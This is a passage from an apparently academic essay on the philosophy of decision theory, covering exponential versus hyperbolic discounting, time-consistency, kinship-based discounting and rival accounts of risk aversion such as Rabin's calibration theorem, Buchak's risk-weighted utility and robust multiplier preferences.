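Even if no single time preference is irrational, an agent's preferences at different times can conflict. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved that, if the weight of an outcome depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting guarantees that a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will carry it out as first intended.

The reason takes a few lines. Let D(t) be the weight of an outcome after a delay of t steps, with D(0) = 1. Compare an outcome i steps away with another t steps after it. Today their relative weight is D(t + i)/D(i). When the first outcome arrives, the relative weight will be D(t)/D(0), which is D(t). If the two ratios differ, we can choose a pair of rewards whose ranking will flip in the meantime. To rule that out for every pair, we need

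D(t + i) = D(t) × D(i)

for all t and i. Setting both to one step gives D(2) = D(1)², adding another step gives D(3) = D(1)³, and so on. If we write γ for D(1), this is the exponential rule D(t) = γ^t. The hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 fails at the second step, because D(1)² is about 0.69 while D(2) is about 0.71.

Strotz's result does not cover agents that attach weights to calendar dates. Suppose an agent weights every date by a hyperbolic curve that starts on 1 January 2026, and keeps using those weights in later years. It discounts hyperbolically but never changes its mind, because the weight of each date is fixed. Its preferences are still peculiar in that it treats a one-day wait differently in 2026 and in 2036.

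An agent whose preferences reverse over time can lose money to anyone who foresees the reversal. In Yudkowsky's example, a person pays a dollar in 2008 to receive option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010. In 2009 she pays another dollar to switch back to B. She ends up with the option she started with and is two dollars poorer.

Economists commonly took this threat as proof that only exponential discounting is rational. The preprint on temporal neutrality raises two doubts. First, a person whose answers look hyperbolic in a single sitting has not yet reversed her preferences, and nobody can exploit her if she then keeps to her plan. Second, the mere possibility of exploitation may not matter much. A person who discounts at 5% in every period except one, when she discounts at 4.99%, can be exploited in principle, but only by someone ready to take advantage of a deviation of a hundredth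 of a percentage point.

### From temporal neutrality to a constant rate

In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) tries to give exponential discounting a better foundation. The usual axioms for it include Stationarity, which says that adding the same delay to two rewards never changes how an agent ranks them today. Callender finds little appeal in this condition on its own, so he derives it from two others. Consistency requires the ranking of two dated rewards to stay the same as time passes. Invariance requires the ranking to stay the same when the rewards and the moment of choice all move by the same amount.

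If an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, Invariance implies that in thirty days it will prefer $100 that day to $110 the next. Consistency implies that it must already have that preference today. Adding thirty days to both rewards therefore leaves its ranking unchanged, as Stationarity requires. Exponential discounting follows from Stationarity and the other standard axioms. Callender's contribution is to connect the two premises with temporal neutrality. He argues that Consistency expresses the idea that it shouldn't matter where the present is, and Invariance the idea that calendar dates shouldn't matter.

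The derivation is valid, but both premises have exceptions. People may reasonably change their tastes, and someone who comes to prefer coffee ice cream to chocolate violates Consistency without being irrational. Calendar dates also often matter, contrary to Invariance. Strotz's own example was a man who wants champagne on his birthday and not a week later. Katie Steele treats birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne, so that the date becomes part of the outcome, and the preprint endorses this approach. It preserves Invariance by moving some time preferences into the description of what the agent gets. But it is often unclear which ones to move, and *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, by Miller, Norton and Latham, questions whether anyone can cleanly separate a pure preference about time from a preference about what the time brings.

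The larger limitation is that the argument constrains the shape of the discount curve but not the rate. An agent that discounts at 50% a year satisfies both premises, and so does one that doesn't discount at all. Sidgwick would hardly have called the first agent neutral. Callender's premises require the agent's rankings to stay the same as the present moves, but the agent can still give any weight to the time between two rewards.

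The preprint considers a stricter condition that would require a discount rate of zero. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would have to prefer it regardless of when each car arrives, even if the blue car comes immediately and the red one in a hundred years. This example rules out discounting, but the formula given for the condition does not, because it compares only outcomes that arrive on the same date, and an exponential discounter would satisfy it. Someone who thinks preferences are beyond criticism need not accept the stricter condition. The preprint concludes that a Humean can require at most a constant rate, and that requiring a zero rate probably means giving up Hume's view. Greene, who thinks discounting is irrational in itself, would accept that consequence.

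### Discounting that levels off

Yudkowsky's huge figures depend on the exponential curve, because an exponential weight eventually falls below any positive number. A defender of time preference therefore has a moral reason to reject exponential discounting, the only kind that Strotz's result allows. At 1% a year, one person today outweighs a billion people about 2,060 years from now. Lloyd thinks no delay could justify saving the one person instead of the billion, and concludes that the weight of the duty to save must level off above zero.

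Suppose that half of the duty never fades and the other half shrinks by 10% a year, so that

D(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^t

With this curve, one person today never outweighs two later people, however distant they are. But the duty is now time-inconsistent. For example, suppose the agent can save either 100 people in twenty years or 110 people in twenty-five. Today, the first group has a weight of about 56 and the second about 59, so the agent should plan to save the 110. Twenty years later, the weights are 100 and about 87, so it should save the 100 instead.

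Lloyd accepts this and argues that duties can reverse in ordinary life. He imagines a morally perfect man who is setting up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, so he wants the foundation to fund a museum of ancient Mesopotamia. A reliable oracle tells him she will die in several decades and he will then marry a cancer researcher, whose work he will have more reason to support. Out of loyalty to his present wife, he has some reason to write a charter that his later self cannot change, even though he knows his later self will also act well.

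The example makes it plausible that a good person's duties can conflict over time in ways he can foresee. It is less clear whether the example helps with the two groups of people in the rescue case. The man's duties change because he loses one wife and marries another. In the rescue case, the only change is that both dates are twenty years closer, and the dispute is about whether that alone can alter a duty.

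### Kin, strangers and later selves

Special relationships might justify discounting more directly, if people have weaker ties to later generations. Nicholas Stern, who discounted future welfare only for the risk of extinction, described this as the only ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction". Mogensen (2019) develops it as "discounting for kinship" in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, where δ is the rate of pure time preference. Under common-sense morality, people may favour their children and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren. If this permission weakens with each generation, people may give each generation's welfare less weight than the previous generation's.

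This answers Caney's objection that dates don't affect anyone's moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else because of his relationship to her, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone should care most about her. In the same way, a parent can care more about a child than about a distant descendant and still regard them as equals.

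One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to justify an ordinary discount rate was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so seem much stronger if the one is your own child.

Parfit's other objection was that kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so when the tie has faded, a descendant should still count for as much as a living stranger. This rules out a constant discount rate. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would be acceptable only to someone who valued one living relative above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen calls excessive "clan loyalty". Mogensen accepts that the rate must fall and that a society's plans may therefore be time-inconsistent, but he doesn't think this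 makes the society irrational. Two people who disagree about a claim aren't being inconsistent, and the members of a society at times centuries apart are different people with different loyalties.

Kinship also gives no reason to favor present strangers over future ones. A rich country choosing between cutting emissions and funding clean water may be choosing between future and present people in poor countries, most of whom are equally unrelated to its citizens. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for everyone now alive. He compares it to two mothers who can rescue two of three drowning people only by acting together. Each mother has one child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Likewise, humanity as a whole may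 have more reason to care about the next generation, which consists of its children, than about later ones. The argument works only if "the world community" can have reasons that its members lack, and Mogensen leaves open what sort of group that would be.

If kinship justifies the discount, time is only a proxy for kinship. Suppose a couple's child will spend two hundred years in suspended animation and then wake. Pure time preference would give the child's welfare on waking very little weight, whereas discounting for kinship would give it the full weight of a son or daughter. Lloyd excludes kinship from Robust Temporalism because distance in time only imperfectly tracks distance in relation. His own theory is a harder case because it bases the discount on the overlap between moral agents' regions of concern, rather than on time itself, but that overlap always shrinks with time.

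A person's concern for her own future can follow the same pattern. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as continuity of memory, intention and character, and these connections usually weaken over decades. On that view, someone may care less about herself at eighty for much the same reason she cares less about a remote descendant. Lloyd cites studies in which people represented their future selves more like other people than like their present selves. Mogensen, citing Arif Ahmed, notes that on Parfit's account of persons a prudent individual's preferences can also be time-inconsistent.

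This sort of discounting combines a value with a belief. How much a woman cares about people connected to her is part of her values, but how closely she will be connected to herself at eighty is a question of fact, and she may get it wrong. If she learns that people's characters change less after forty than she thought, she should discount her old age less, even though her values have not changed.

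## Risk aversion as part of what the agent wants

An agent that refuses a gamble may know the odds exactly and still prefer the safe option. In that case, its risk aversion is part of its motivation, as pure time preference is, and better information about the odds would not remove it. Accounts differ on where in the agent's motivation this attitude lies. It may be in how much the agent wants each outcome, in a policy for pursuing outcomes it already wants, or in a desire about the chances themselves.

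### The curve of the utility function

On the oldest of these views, risk aversion is the curvature of the utility function. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man should sell it for 9,000 ducats, although it pays 10,000 on average, and that a rich man should buy it at that price. He explained both judgments by supposing that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. On this assumption, the ticket is worth about 3,580 ducats to the poor man if he owns 1,000, and about 9,540 to someone who owns 100,000.

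Bernoulli started from the usefulness of money and worked out which gambles to accept. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern went in the other direction. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the agent maximises the average of some utility function. That function can be inferred from those preferences, as it was for the traveller to Cardiff.

In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt found a way to measure the curve at each level of wealth w:

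A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

Here u′ is the utility of one more dollar, and u″ is the rate at which u′ changes as wealth grows. Dividing by u′ cancels the arbitrary scale of the utility function. For a small gamble, the certainty equivalent is below the average payoff by about half of A times the variance. Bernoulli's logarithm gives A = 1/w, so a person becomes less cautious as they get richer, while under CARA A equals α at any wealth. A half-chance of $10 has an average payoff of $5 and a variance of 25, so at α = 0.01 this approximation gives a certainty equivalent of about $4.88, the same as the earlier value.

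### Is the curve an attitude to risk?

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would get as much out of the second $50 as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives them both a curved utility function, which seems right for Alice but wrong for Bob.

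The method can also attribute risk aversion to someone who seems to have none. *What is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) retells Bengt Hansson's story about a professional gambler who won't trade his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he must be risk-averse. The gambler replies that his profession has made him neutral about risk, and that he has almost no use for a second or third copy. If he is right, his diminishing marginal utility is an attitude to books, and it affects his choice of gambles only because some gambles have books as prizes.

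Defenders of the utility curve can question whether anyone knows how much they value an outcome before considering which gambles they would accept for it. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the gambler doesn't need a precise measurement to know that his reason for refusing is different from a dislike of risk. The other common defence is formalism. A formalist uses utilities only to represent preferences, so he doesn't need to distinguish two motives that always produce the same choices. But he then can't say that someone chose an option *because* it had the highest expected utility, or use the theory to advise someone whose preferences are still unsettled.

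Stefánsson and Bradley concede that this complaint against the curve is weak unless utility can be measured without already assuming the orthodox treatment of gambles. Otherwise, someone could say that it is meaningless to claim Bob values money linearly. The two rival theories below each propose a way to make such a measurement.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin gave a reason to doubt the curvature account without relying on introspection. Suppose an agent turns down a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor it is. This seems like ordinary caution. Rabin proved that if the agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function never bends upwards, it must also turn down a 50/50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount of money.

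To see why, divide the agent's wealth into blocks of $110. Refusing the bet shows that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. On average, then, a dollar just above the agent's present wealth is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar just below it. Since the agent would refuse the bet at any wealth, a dollar in any block is worth, on average, at most 10/11 of a dollar in the block below.

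Suppose a dollar in the $110 block just below the agent's present wealth is worth 1 unit on average. The first $110 that the agent could gain is then worth at most 100 units, the next $110 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so no prize is worth more than 1,100 units. Below present wealth, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the block above it. The nine blocks in a loss of $990 are therefore worth at least 1,493 units in total, so no prize can make up for an equal chance of losing $990.

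An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) makes the same choices between bets whatever its wealth. If its risk-aversion coefficient α is 0.001 per dollar, it refuses a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or win $110, and it refuses any 50/50 bet that risks $700, however large the prize.

Rabin also has results that don't require the agent to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. If an agent turns down a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever its lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 it will turn down a 50/50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

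Many people have the first preference, but hardly anyone has the second. Armendt therefore says in *On Risk and Rationality* that the theorem "strongly suggests" that concave utility functions can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. A defender of expected utility could call the refusals of small bets irrational, but then the utility curve no longer explains them. Rabin suspected that part of the explanation is loss aversion, in which people measure outcomes from their current position and give losses more weight than equal gains. That may be correct, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that utility depends on total wealth.

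The theorem shows that the caution most people have about small stakes must come largely from something other than the curvature of their utility functions. Bernoulli's explanation still works for stakes that are large relative to a person's wealth, and the theorem doesn't show that a sharply curved utility function is incoherent.

### Buchak's risk function

Buchak's explanation is that Bob cares about how a gamble is structured as a whole, such as how bad its worst result is, and expected utility theory has no place for this. She adds a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂ that has probability p, the risk-weighted expected utility is

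REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The agent values a gamble by taking the utility of the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the improvement. The risk function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a fair coin flip for 1 unit of utility or nothing is worth (1/2)², or 0.25 units. So if Bob has this risk function and values money linearly, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to him, and he would take a sure $30 instead.

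For more than two outcomes, we rank them from worst to best and repeat the last step for each:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and so on up to Pₙ. A gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4 pays $2 on average. Bob counts the first $1 as certain, adds (1/2)² of the next $1 and (1/4)² of the last $2, and values the gamble at about $1.38. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

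The theory lets an agent be cautious about small stakes without being absurdly cautious about large ones. Suppose someone values money linearly and has r(1/2) = 0.47. She refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a fair coin flip, because 0.47 × 110 is less than 0.53 × 100. But she will risk $1,000 to win anything above about $1,128, whereas the agent in Rabin's theorem would refuse any prize.

### The Allais choices

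The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known choices that expected utility theory can't represent. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, of which one is drawn at random, and four gambles on the result:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them a millionaire for certain. They also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is five times larger. Let $0 have a utility of 0. Preferring A to B then requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring D to C requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can satisfy both conditions.

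The choices violate the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two gambles should not depend on the states where they pay the same. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

Buchak's theory allows both preferences. With r(p) = p², and utilities of 1 for $1m and 2 for $5m, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901. C is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, and D is worth 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. The preferences differ because raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds about 0.02 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.002. With this risk function, preferring A to B still requires some curvature in the utility function. If $5m had five times the utility of $1m, B would be worth about 1.02, more than A.

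The popularity of the Allais choices does not make them rational. In the review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed notes that a mismatch between the orthodox theory and people's practice may be "neither here nor there" from a normative perspective. So Buchak also has to explain what a rational person could be doing when making these choices.

### Neither a belief nor a desire

Buchak argues that an agent has to settle three questions before it can choose: how much it wants each outcome, how likely each act is to produce it, and how to pursue its aims when it can't be sure of achieving them all. Two people might agree on the value of every sum of money and on every probability, but disagree about whether the better way to pursue money is to secure a moderate amount or to keep a large amount possible. Orthodox theory requires everyone to answer the third question by averaging the values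 of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Buchak thinks rationality allows different answers, just as it allows people to want different things.

The risk function is separate from the agent's beliefs. If an agent with r(p) = p² gives heads and tails each a probability of 1/2, it values a bet on either side as though that side had a probability of 1/4. If those values reflected its beliefs, the agent would think that whichever side it bets on becomes less likely. Buchak's axioms exclude this kind of pessimism by requiring the agent to have one stable set of probabilities, which its choices of what to bet on reveal. An agent that is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails gives each a probability of 1/2, whatever its risk function.

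Buchak doesn't think the risk function is a desire either, because it doesn't describe how the agent would like the world to be. She says it "measures how an agent structures the realization of his aims".

She also shows how an agent's choices can separate the risk function from the utilities. Suppose Bob values money linearly and has r(1/2) = 1/3, so that the worse side of a coin flip has twice the weight of the better side. If heads is the worse side, he will give up $20 on tails to gain $10 on heads. He is therefore indifferent in each of these three pairs of flips, which give the payoff for heads first:

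- $10 and $150, or $0 and $170
- $110 and $150, or $100 and $170
- $10 and $50, or $0 and $70

An expected utility maximiser with these three indifferences would also have to be indifferent between a gamble that pays $110 on heads and $50 on tails and one that pays $100 on heads and $70 on tails. Bob prefers the second, because tails is now the worse side and he doesn't want to lose $20 there. By the orthodox axiom, he is valuing the same $10 inconsistently. Buchak replaces that axiom with a weaker one, under which such trades reveal differences in utility only when the gambles rank the states in the same order. A full set of preferences that satisfies her axioms then fixes the probabilities, the risk function and the utilities (up to the usual choice of scale).

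This answers the demand for another way to measure utility, but it relies on Buchak's axioms, so someone who thinks rational agents must obey the stronger axiom will not accept the measurement.

### The cost of refusing information

Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that people who violate the principle can be led into plans that are worse by their own standards. For example, an agent with the preferences just described values A at 1 and B at 0.9901. Before she chooses between them, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and to give her a gift worth 0.001 utils for listening.

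If the ticket is not among the first eleven, A and B both pay $1m. If it is, B offers a 10/11 chance of $5m, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her, while A is still worth 1, so she would switch to B. She can foresee this, so listening amounts to getting B plus the gift, worth 0.9911 in total. She therefore refuses the information and the gift, and takes A. Yet if she had accepted both and kept A, she would have been better off by the value of the gift whichever ticket won.

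She switches to B because she learns something new, so the switch isn't time-inconsistent. But she has a reason to avoid learning a relevant fact even when someone pays her to learn it, and an expected utility maximiser would never have such a reason in a case like this.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that choosing a plan is irrational if another available plan does better in every possible state, but she replies that no rational agent with these preferences has to do that. A resolute agent decides on the best plan at the beginning and sticks to it, so she takes the gift and keeps A. A sophisticated agent treats her later choices as fixed by her later preferences, so keeping A after hearing the news is no more available to her now than another person's choice is. If her earlier and later selves together do worse than they could have, they are like two players whose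 individually rational moves leave both worse off, and most game theorists don't call those players irrational.

Briggs responds that a plan can be available even if the agent can never choose all of it at once, because the agent only needs to take each step when it comes. This seems right about agents that can make and keep resolutions, but those agents can also avoid the loss. The objection is strongest against an agent that foresees its later choice and could commit itself, but refuses to. Buchak accepts that anyone who combines sophisticated choice with the view that such losses are irrational must reject her theory.

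Briggs also points out a practical difficulty. An expected utility maximiser can decide what she would do if the ticket were among the first eleven without considering the other 89, but an agent with Buchak's preferences can't, because how much she values that part of a gamble depends on the rest. Buchak admits that this is a drawback.

### Many gambles over a lifetime

The 89 tickets are a small version of a larger problem, because a person's other gambles are also part of what she faces. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational people should be guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, given common assumptions about how they choose over time and frame their decisions. When applied to whole courses of action, she argues, Buchak's theory recommends approximately what expected utility theory does.

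With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value of a gamble is the average outcome of the worse of two independent plays, which gives us a quick way to check this. If a coin flip yields 1 util for a win, the worse play yields 1 only if both win, so the flip is worth 1/4 util to the agent. Suppose she will face a hundred such flips, the utils add up, and she can take a sure 0.4 utils instead of each flip. If she considers the flips one by one, she will always take the 0.4. But the worse of two runs of a hundred flips averages about 47 wins, since both runs will probably be close to 50. If she considers the hundred choices together, the flips are worth about 47 utils to her and the sure amounts only 40, so she should take the flips.

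An agent could avoid this result by framing each choice separately, but Thoma argues that this undermines the claim that the theory captures a steady disposition towards risk. Whether the agent takes the flip would then depend on how she happens to group her choices.

The convergence requires many gambles that are largely independent, with none so large that it outweighs the rest. A decision about emigrating or having a dangerous operation may not belong to such a set, so the risk function can still make a difference there. For everyday sums of money, Thoma's objection is hard to avoid. This is awkward for Buchak, because she used refusals of small bets as part of her case against explaining risk aversion by the curve of the utility function.

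Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, find a related difficulty in the Allais choices. "A million dollars" is shorthand for an outcome that includes the rest of the winner's life, which may go well or badly. Gamble A is therefore no longer a certainty, and the extra weight on reaching certainty no longer clearly favours it. They find that Buchak's model is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse on one natural way of writing out the Allais gambles in full.

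### Redescribing the outcomes

Richard Pettigrew thinks Buchak is right about which preferences are rational but wrong that explaining them requires a third attitude. He argues that if an agent cares about how she gets an outcome, we should count that as part of the outcome. He sets out this strategy in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), one of a series of posts on her book.

To describe Bob in this way, we take the amount each outcome contributes to a gamble's value under Buchak's formula and divide it by the outcome's probability to get a new utility. In a coin flip for 1 util with r(p) = p², winning contributes 0.25 and has a probability of 1/2, so winning *in this gamble* has a new utility of 0.5. Multiplying the new utility by the probability gives 0.25 again. Bob now maximises an expected utility, and his caution is again part of what he wants.

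Buchak had earlier argued that no redescription of this kind could be both consistent and suitably constrained. She concedes that Pettigrew found one, but objects that its utilities are "a muddle" of two different attitudes. Take a gamble whose outcomes have original utilities of 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pettigrew's redescription changes these utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest number. Since the zero point is arbitrary, we may subtract 5 from each original utility, but the new utilities then become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome has the highest number. The new utilities therefore don't correspond to any ranking of outcomes that the agent could recognise as hers.

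Pettigrew also argues directly for expected utility, on grounds of accuracy. Suppose a bet that a fair coin lands heads pays 100 utils, and a bet on tails pays the same. An agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25, while an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The first agent's squared errors therefore always sum to 6,250 and the second's to 5,000, so the first agent's estimates are less accurate.

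Buchak replies that the value of an act to an agent serves to rank acts as means to the agent's ends, not to estimate how the act will turn out. Adding up errors equally, she argues, assumes that good and bad results matter equally in the ranking, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair, but it means, as she acknowledges, that her agent can't be trying to estimate the values of acts accurately in the ordinary sense.

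### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that Bob's caution isn't about money, but they think it must be a desire by her own account of what desires are. On that account, a desire is an attitude that we try to make the world fit. Bob wants good results to be spread evenly over the ways the world might turn out, and he tries to bring that about by turning down risky bets and hedging the ones he has.

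They put this desire into the utility function by extending Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents desire propositions to different degrees. One such proposition is "the chance of winning $100 is one half". Suppose Bob desires $100 with strength 1 and $50 with strength 0.5, so that he values money linearly. If he desires the half-chance of $100 with a strength of only 0.4, he still prefers the sure $50. Alice may instead value chances linearly and money nonlinearly. Unlike Pettigrew's new utilities, these strengths of desire apply to things that people recognisably want.

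Attitudes to risk can then vary with what is at stake. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a gambler who maximises his average winnings in a casino but is extremely careful with his health. In their theory, his desires about chances of money differ from his desires about chances of health. Buchak gives each agent a single risk function, so she would have to attribute the difference to the curvature of the gambler's utility function.

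Their theory also covers preferences that Buchak's doesn't. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. Most people think heads is equally likely on both, but would pay more for a bet on the fair coin. In Buchak's theory the two bets have the same value, since each wins with a probability of 1/2. In Stefánsson and Bradley's, the bet on the fair coin gives a half-chance of the prize, while the other gives either a certainty of the prize or no chance of it. If someone values the certainty at 1, no chance at 0 and a half-chance at 0.6, the bet on the fair coin is worth 0.6 and the other is worth 0.5, the average of 1 and 0.

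However, anyone who gives a half-chance of $100 a strength of 0.6 and values money linearly will prefer the half-chance to a sure $50. A person who prefers the fair coin and is also cautious about money must therefore have a utility function for money that curves enough to outweigh her attitude to chances. Stefánsson and Bradley accept this combination and draw curves that fit it. But her desires about chances, which were supposed to explain caution like Bob's, then make her bolder at even odds, and her caution comes instead from the curvature of her utility function.

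Stefánsson and Bradley showed in earlier work that valuing every lottery at the average of its prizes amounts to not caring what chance an outcome had once one knows whether it happened. On their theory, an agent with Bob's attitude must therefore sometimes care about past chances. They think this is permissible, since it concerns what the agent values and involves no inconsistency. It is even attractive in some cases. If two patients need the same kidney, the one who doesn't receive it may still have reason to care that she had a fair chance. But someone who has just won $100 on a coin flip may be as pleased as if a friend had handed it to him, and still refuse the next flip. His caution fits Buchak's description better, as a policy for getting money rather than a wish about how the chances should have been.

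## Risk aversion as a belief about the odds or about ruin

The agent that suspected a loaded coin valued every dollar equally and still preferred a sure $40 to the flip. Its caution came from its world model and would have gone away with better information about the coin. The most ambitious version of this idea is that agents are only ever cautious because they expect worse odds than the stated ones or expect that a loss would stop them from earning anything later.

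### An opponent who shifts the odds

The economists Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, describe a decision maker who has one approximate model of the world, doubts that it is right, and therefore wants a rule that works well for a range of models close to it. We can picture this as a game against an opponent who moves probability towards the results the agent would like least. If moving it were free, the agent would always plan for the worst possible outcome, so the opponent has to pay for departing from the original model. The price depends on relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

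D(q‖p) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

This is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The agent then values a gamble X at

V(X) = min over q of [ E_q(X) + θD(q‖p) ]

where E_q is the average under the shifted probabilities and θ is the price per unit of relative entropy. Economists call these multiplier preferences. A high price means the opponent changes little, and *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the preferences approach expected utility as θ goes to infinity.

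This agent values every dollar equally, yet it makes exactly the same choices as a CARA agent with α = 1/θ. To see why, consider the probabilities

q*ᵢ = pᵢe^(−αxᵢ) / Z, with Z = p₁e^(−αx₁) + … + pₙe^(−αxₙ)

The factor e^(−αxᵢ) shrinks the probability of a result more the better the result is, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If we put q* into the definition of relative entropy and rearrange, we find that for any q at all

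E_q(X) + (1/α)D(q‖p) = −(1/α) ln Z + (1/α)D(q‖q*)

The opponent chooses q to minimize the left side. On the right, the first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. So the opponent chooses q*, and the agent values the gamble at −(1/α) ln Z. Since Z is the average of e^(−αX) under the original odds, this is the CARA agent's certainty equivalent.

Take the coin flip for $100 or nothing, with α = 0.01 and so θ = $100. Z is again 0.684. The shifted chance of heads is 0.5 × e^(−1)/0.684, or about 0.27, so the shifted average is about $27. The relative entropy between a 27% coin and a fair one is about 0.11, and multiplying it by θ gives the opponent a penalty of about $11. The two terms add up to about $38, the same value as before.

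The entropy term distinguishes this agent from one that believes the coin has a 27% chance of heads. An agent with that belief values the flip at $27 and would take a sure $30 over it, while the agent with the opponent would take the flip.

With the same α, the opponent behaves very differently at other stakes (figures rounded):

| Prize for heads | Shifted chance of heads | Shifted average | Entropy term | Value of the flip |
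|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 47.5% | $4.75 | $0.12 | $4.88 |
| $100 | 26.9% | $26.89 | $11.09 | $37.99 |
| $1,000 | 0.005% | $0.05 | $69.26 | $69.31 |

The last row shows why no prize, however large, can make the flip worth more than about $69. A coin that always lands tails has a relative entropy of ln 2 with respect to a fair coin, so swapping one for the other costs the opponent $69.31, which is worth paying when the prize is big enough.

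### Limits instead of a price

We could also let the opponent shift the odds for nothing, but only so far. Conditional value at risk, which banks and insurers use, works like this. It is the average of the worst part of a gamble's results, for example the worst 80%. For the coin flip, the worst 80% consists of the 50% chance of nothing and 30 percentage points of the chance of $100, so the average is 30/0.8, or $37.50. We get the same answer from an opponent who may multiply any probability by up to 1/0.8, or 1.25. The opponent raises the chance of tails from 50% to 62.5%, leaving heads with 37.5%. (Buchak's formula also gives $37.50, with r(1/2) = 0.375, so the same number can come from an attitude to risk that isn't a belief.)

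Hansen and Sargent's constraint preferences put the limit on relative entropy instead. In their slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), the limit fixes the same set of models for every plan the agent evaluates. If the limit is 0.11, the set contains every coin with a chance of heads between about 27% and 73%. The flip for $100 is then worth $27 and the flip for $1,000 is worth $269, so raising the stakes no longer makes the odds worse.

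In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a more general theory, in which the agent can have almost any set of probability distributions and ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, with at least 40 of each. An agent whose set runs from 40% red to 60% red values a $100 bet on either colour at $40. It would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 of each, whichever colour it has to bet on. No single probability could explain this, because the chances of red and black have to add up to one, so at least one of the bets on the first urn would be worth $50 or more.

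Here the set seems to reflect what the agent knows. Someone who knows nothing about the urn might make the same bets, acting as if red were between 40% and 60% likely because she dislikes ambiguity only moderately. Her set would partly express an attitude, and the axioms don't distinguish the two cases. In a theorem in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026), the set contains each distribution for which the agent is more averse to ambiguity than an expected utility maximiser with that distribution. The agent's preferences define the set, so finding a set doesn't tell us what the agent believes.

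Another derivation of the worst-case rule separates the agent's beliefs from its caution. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to several models and dislikes differences between their predictions. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) obtains the rule as the limit in which this dislike becomes infinite. The agent then judges the future by the least favourable pattern of economic growth, and the probabilities of moving in and out of that pattern no longer affect its judgement. Evidence that bad times are rare makes no difference to such an agent as long as they remain possible, so its caution is hard to describe as a belief.

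### Why the shifted odds make poor beliefs

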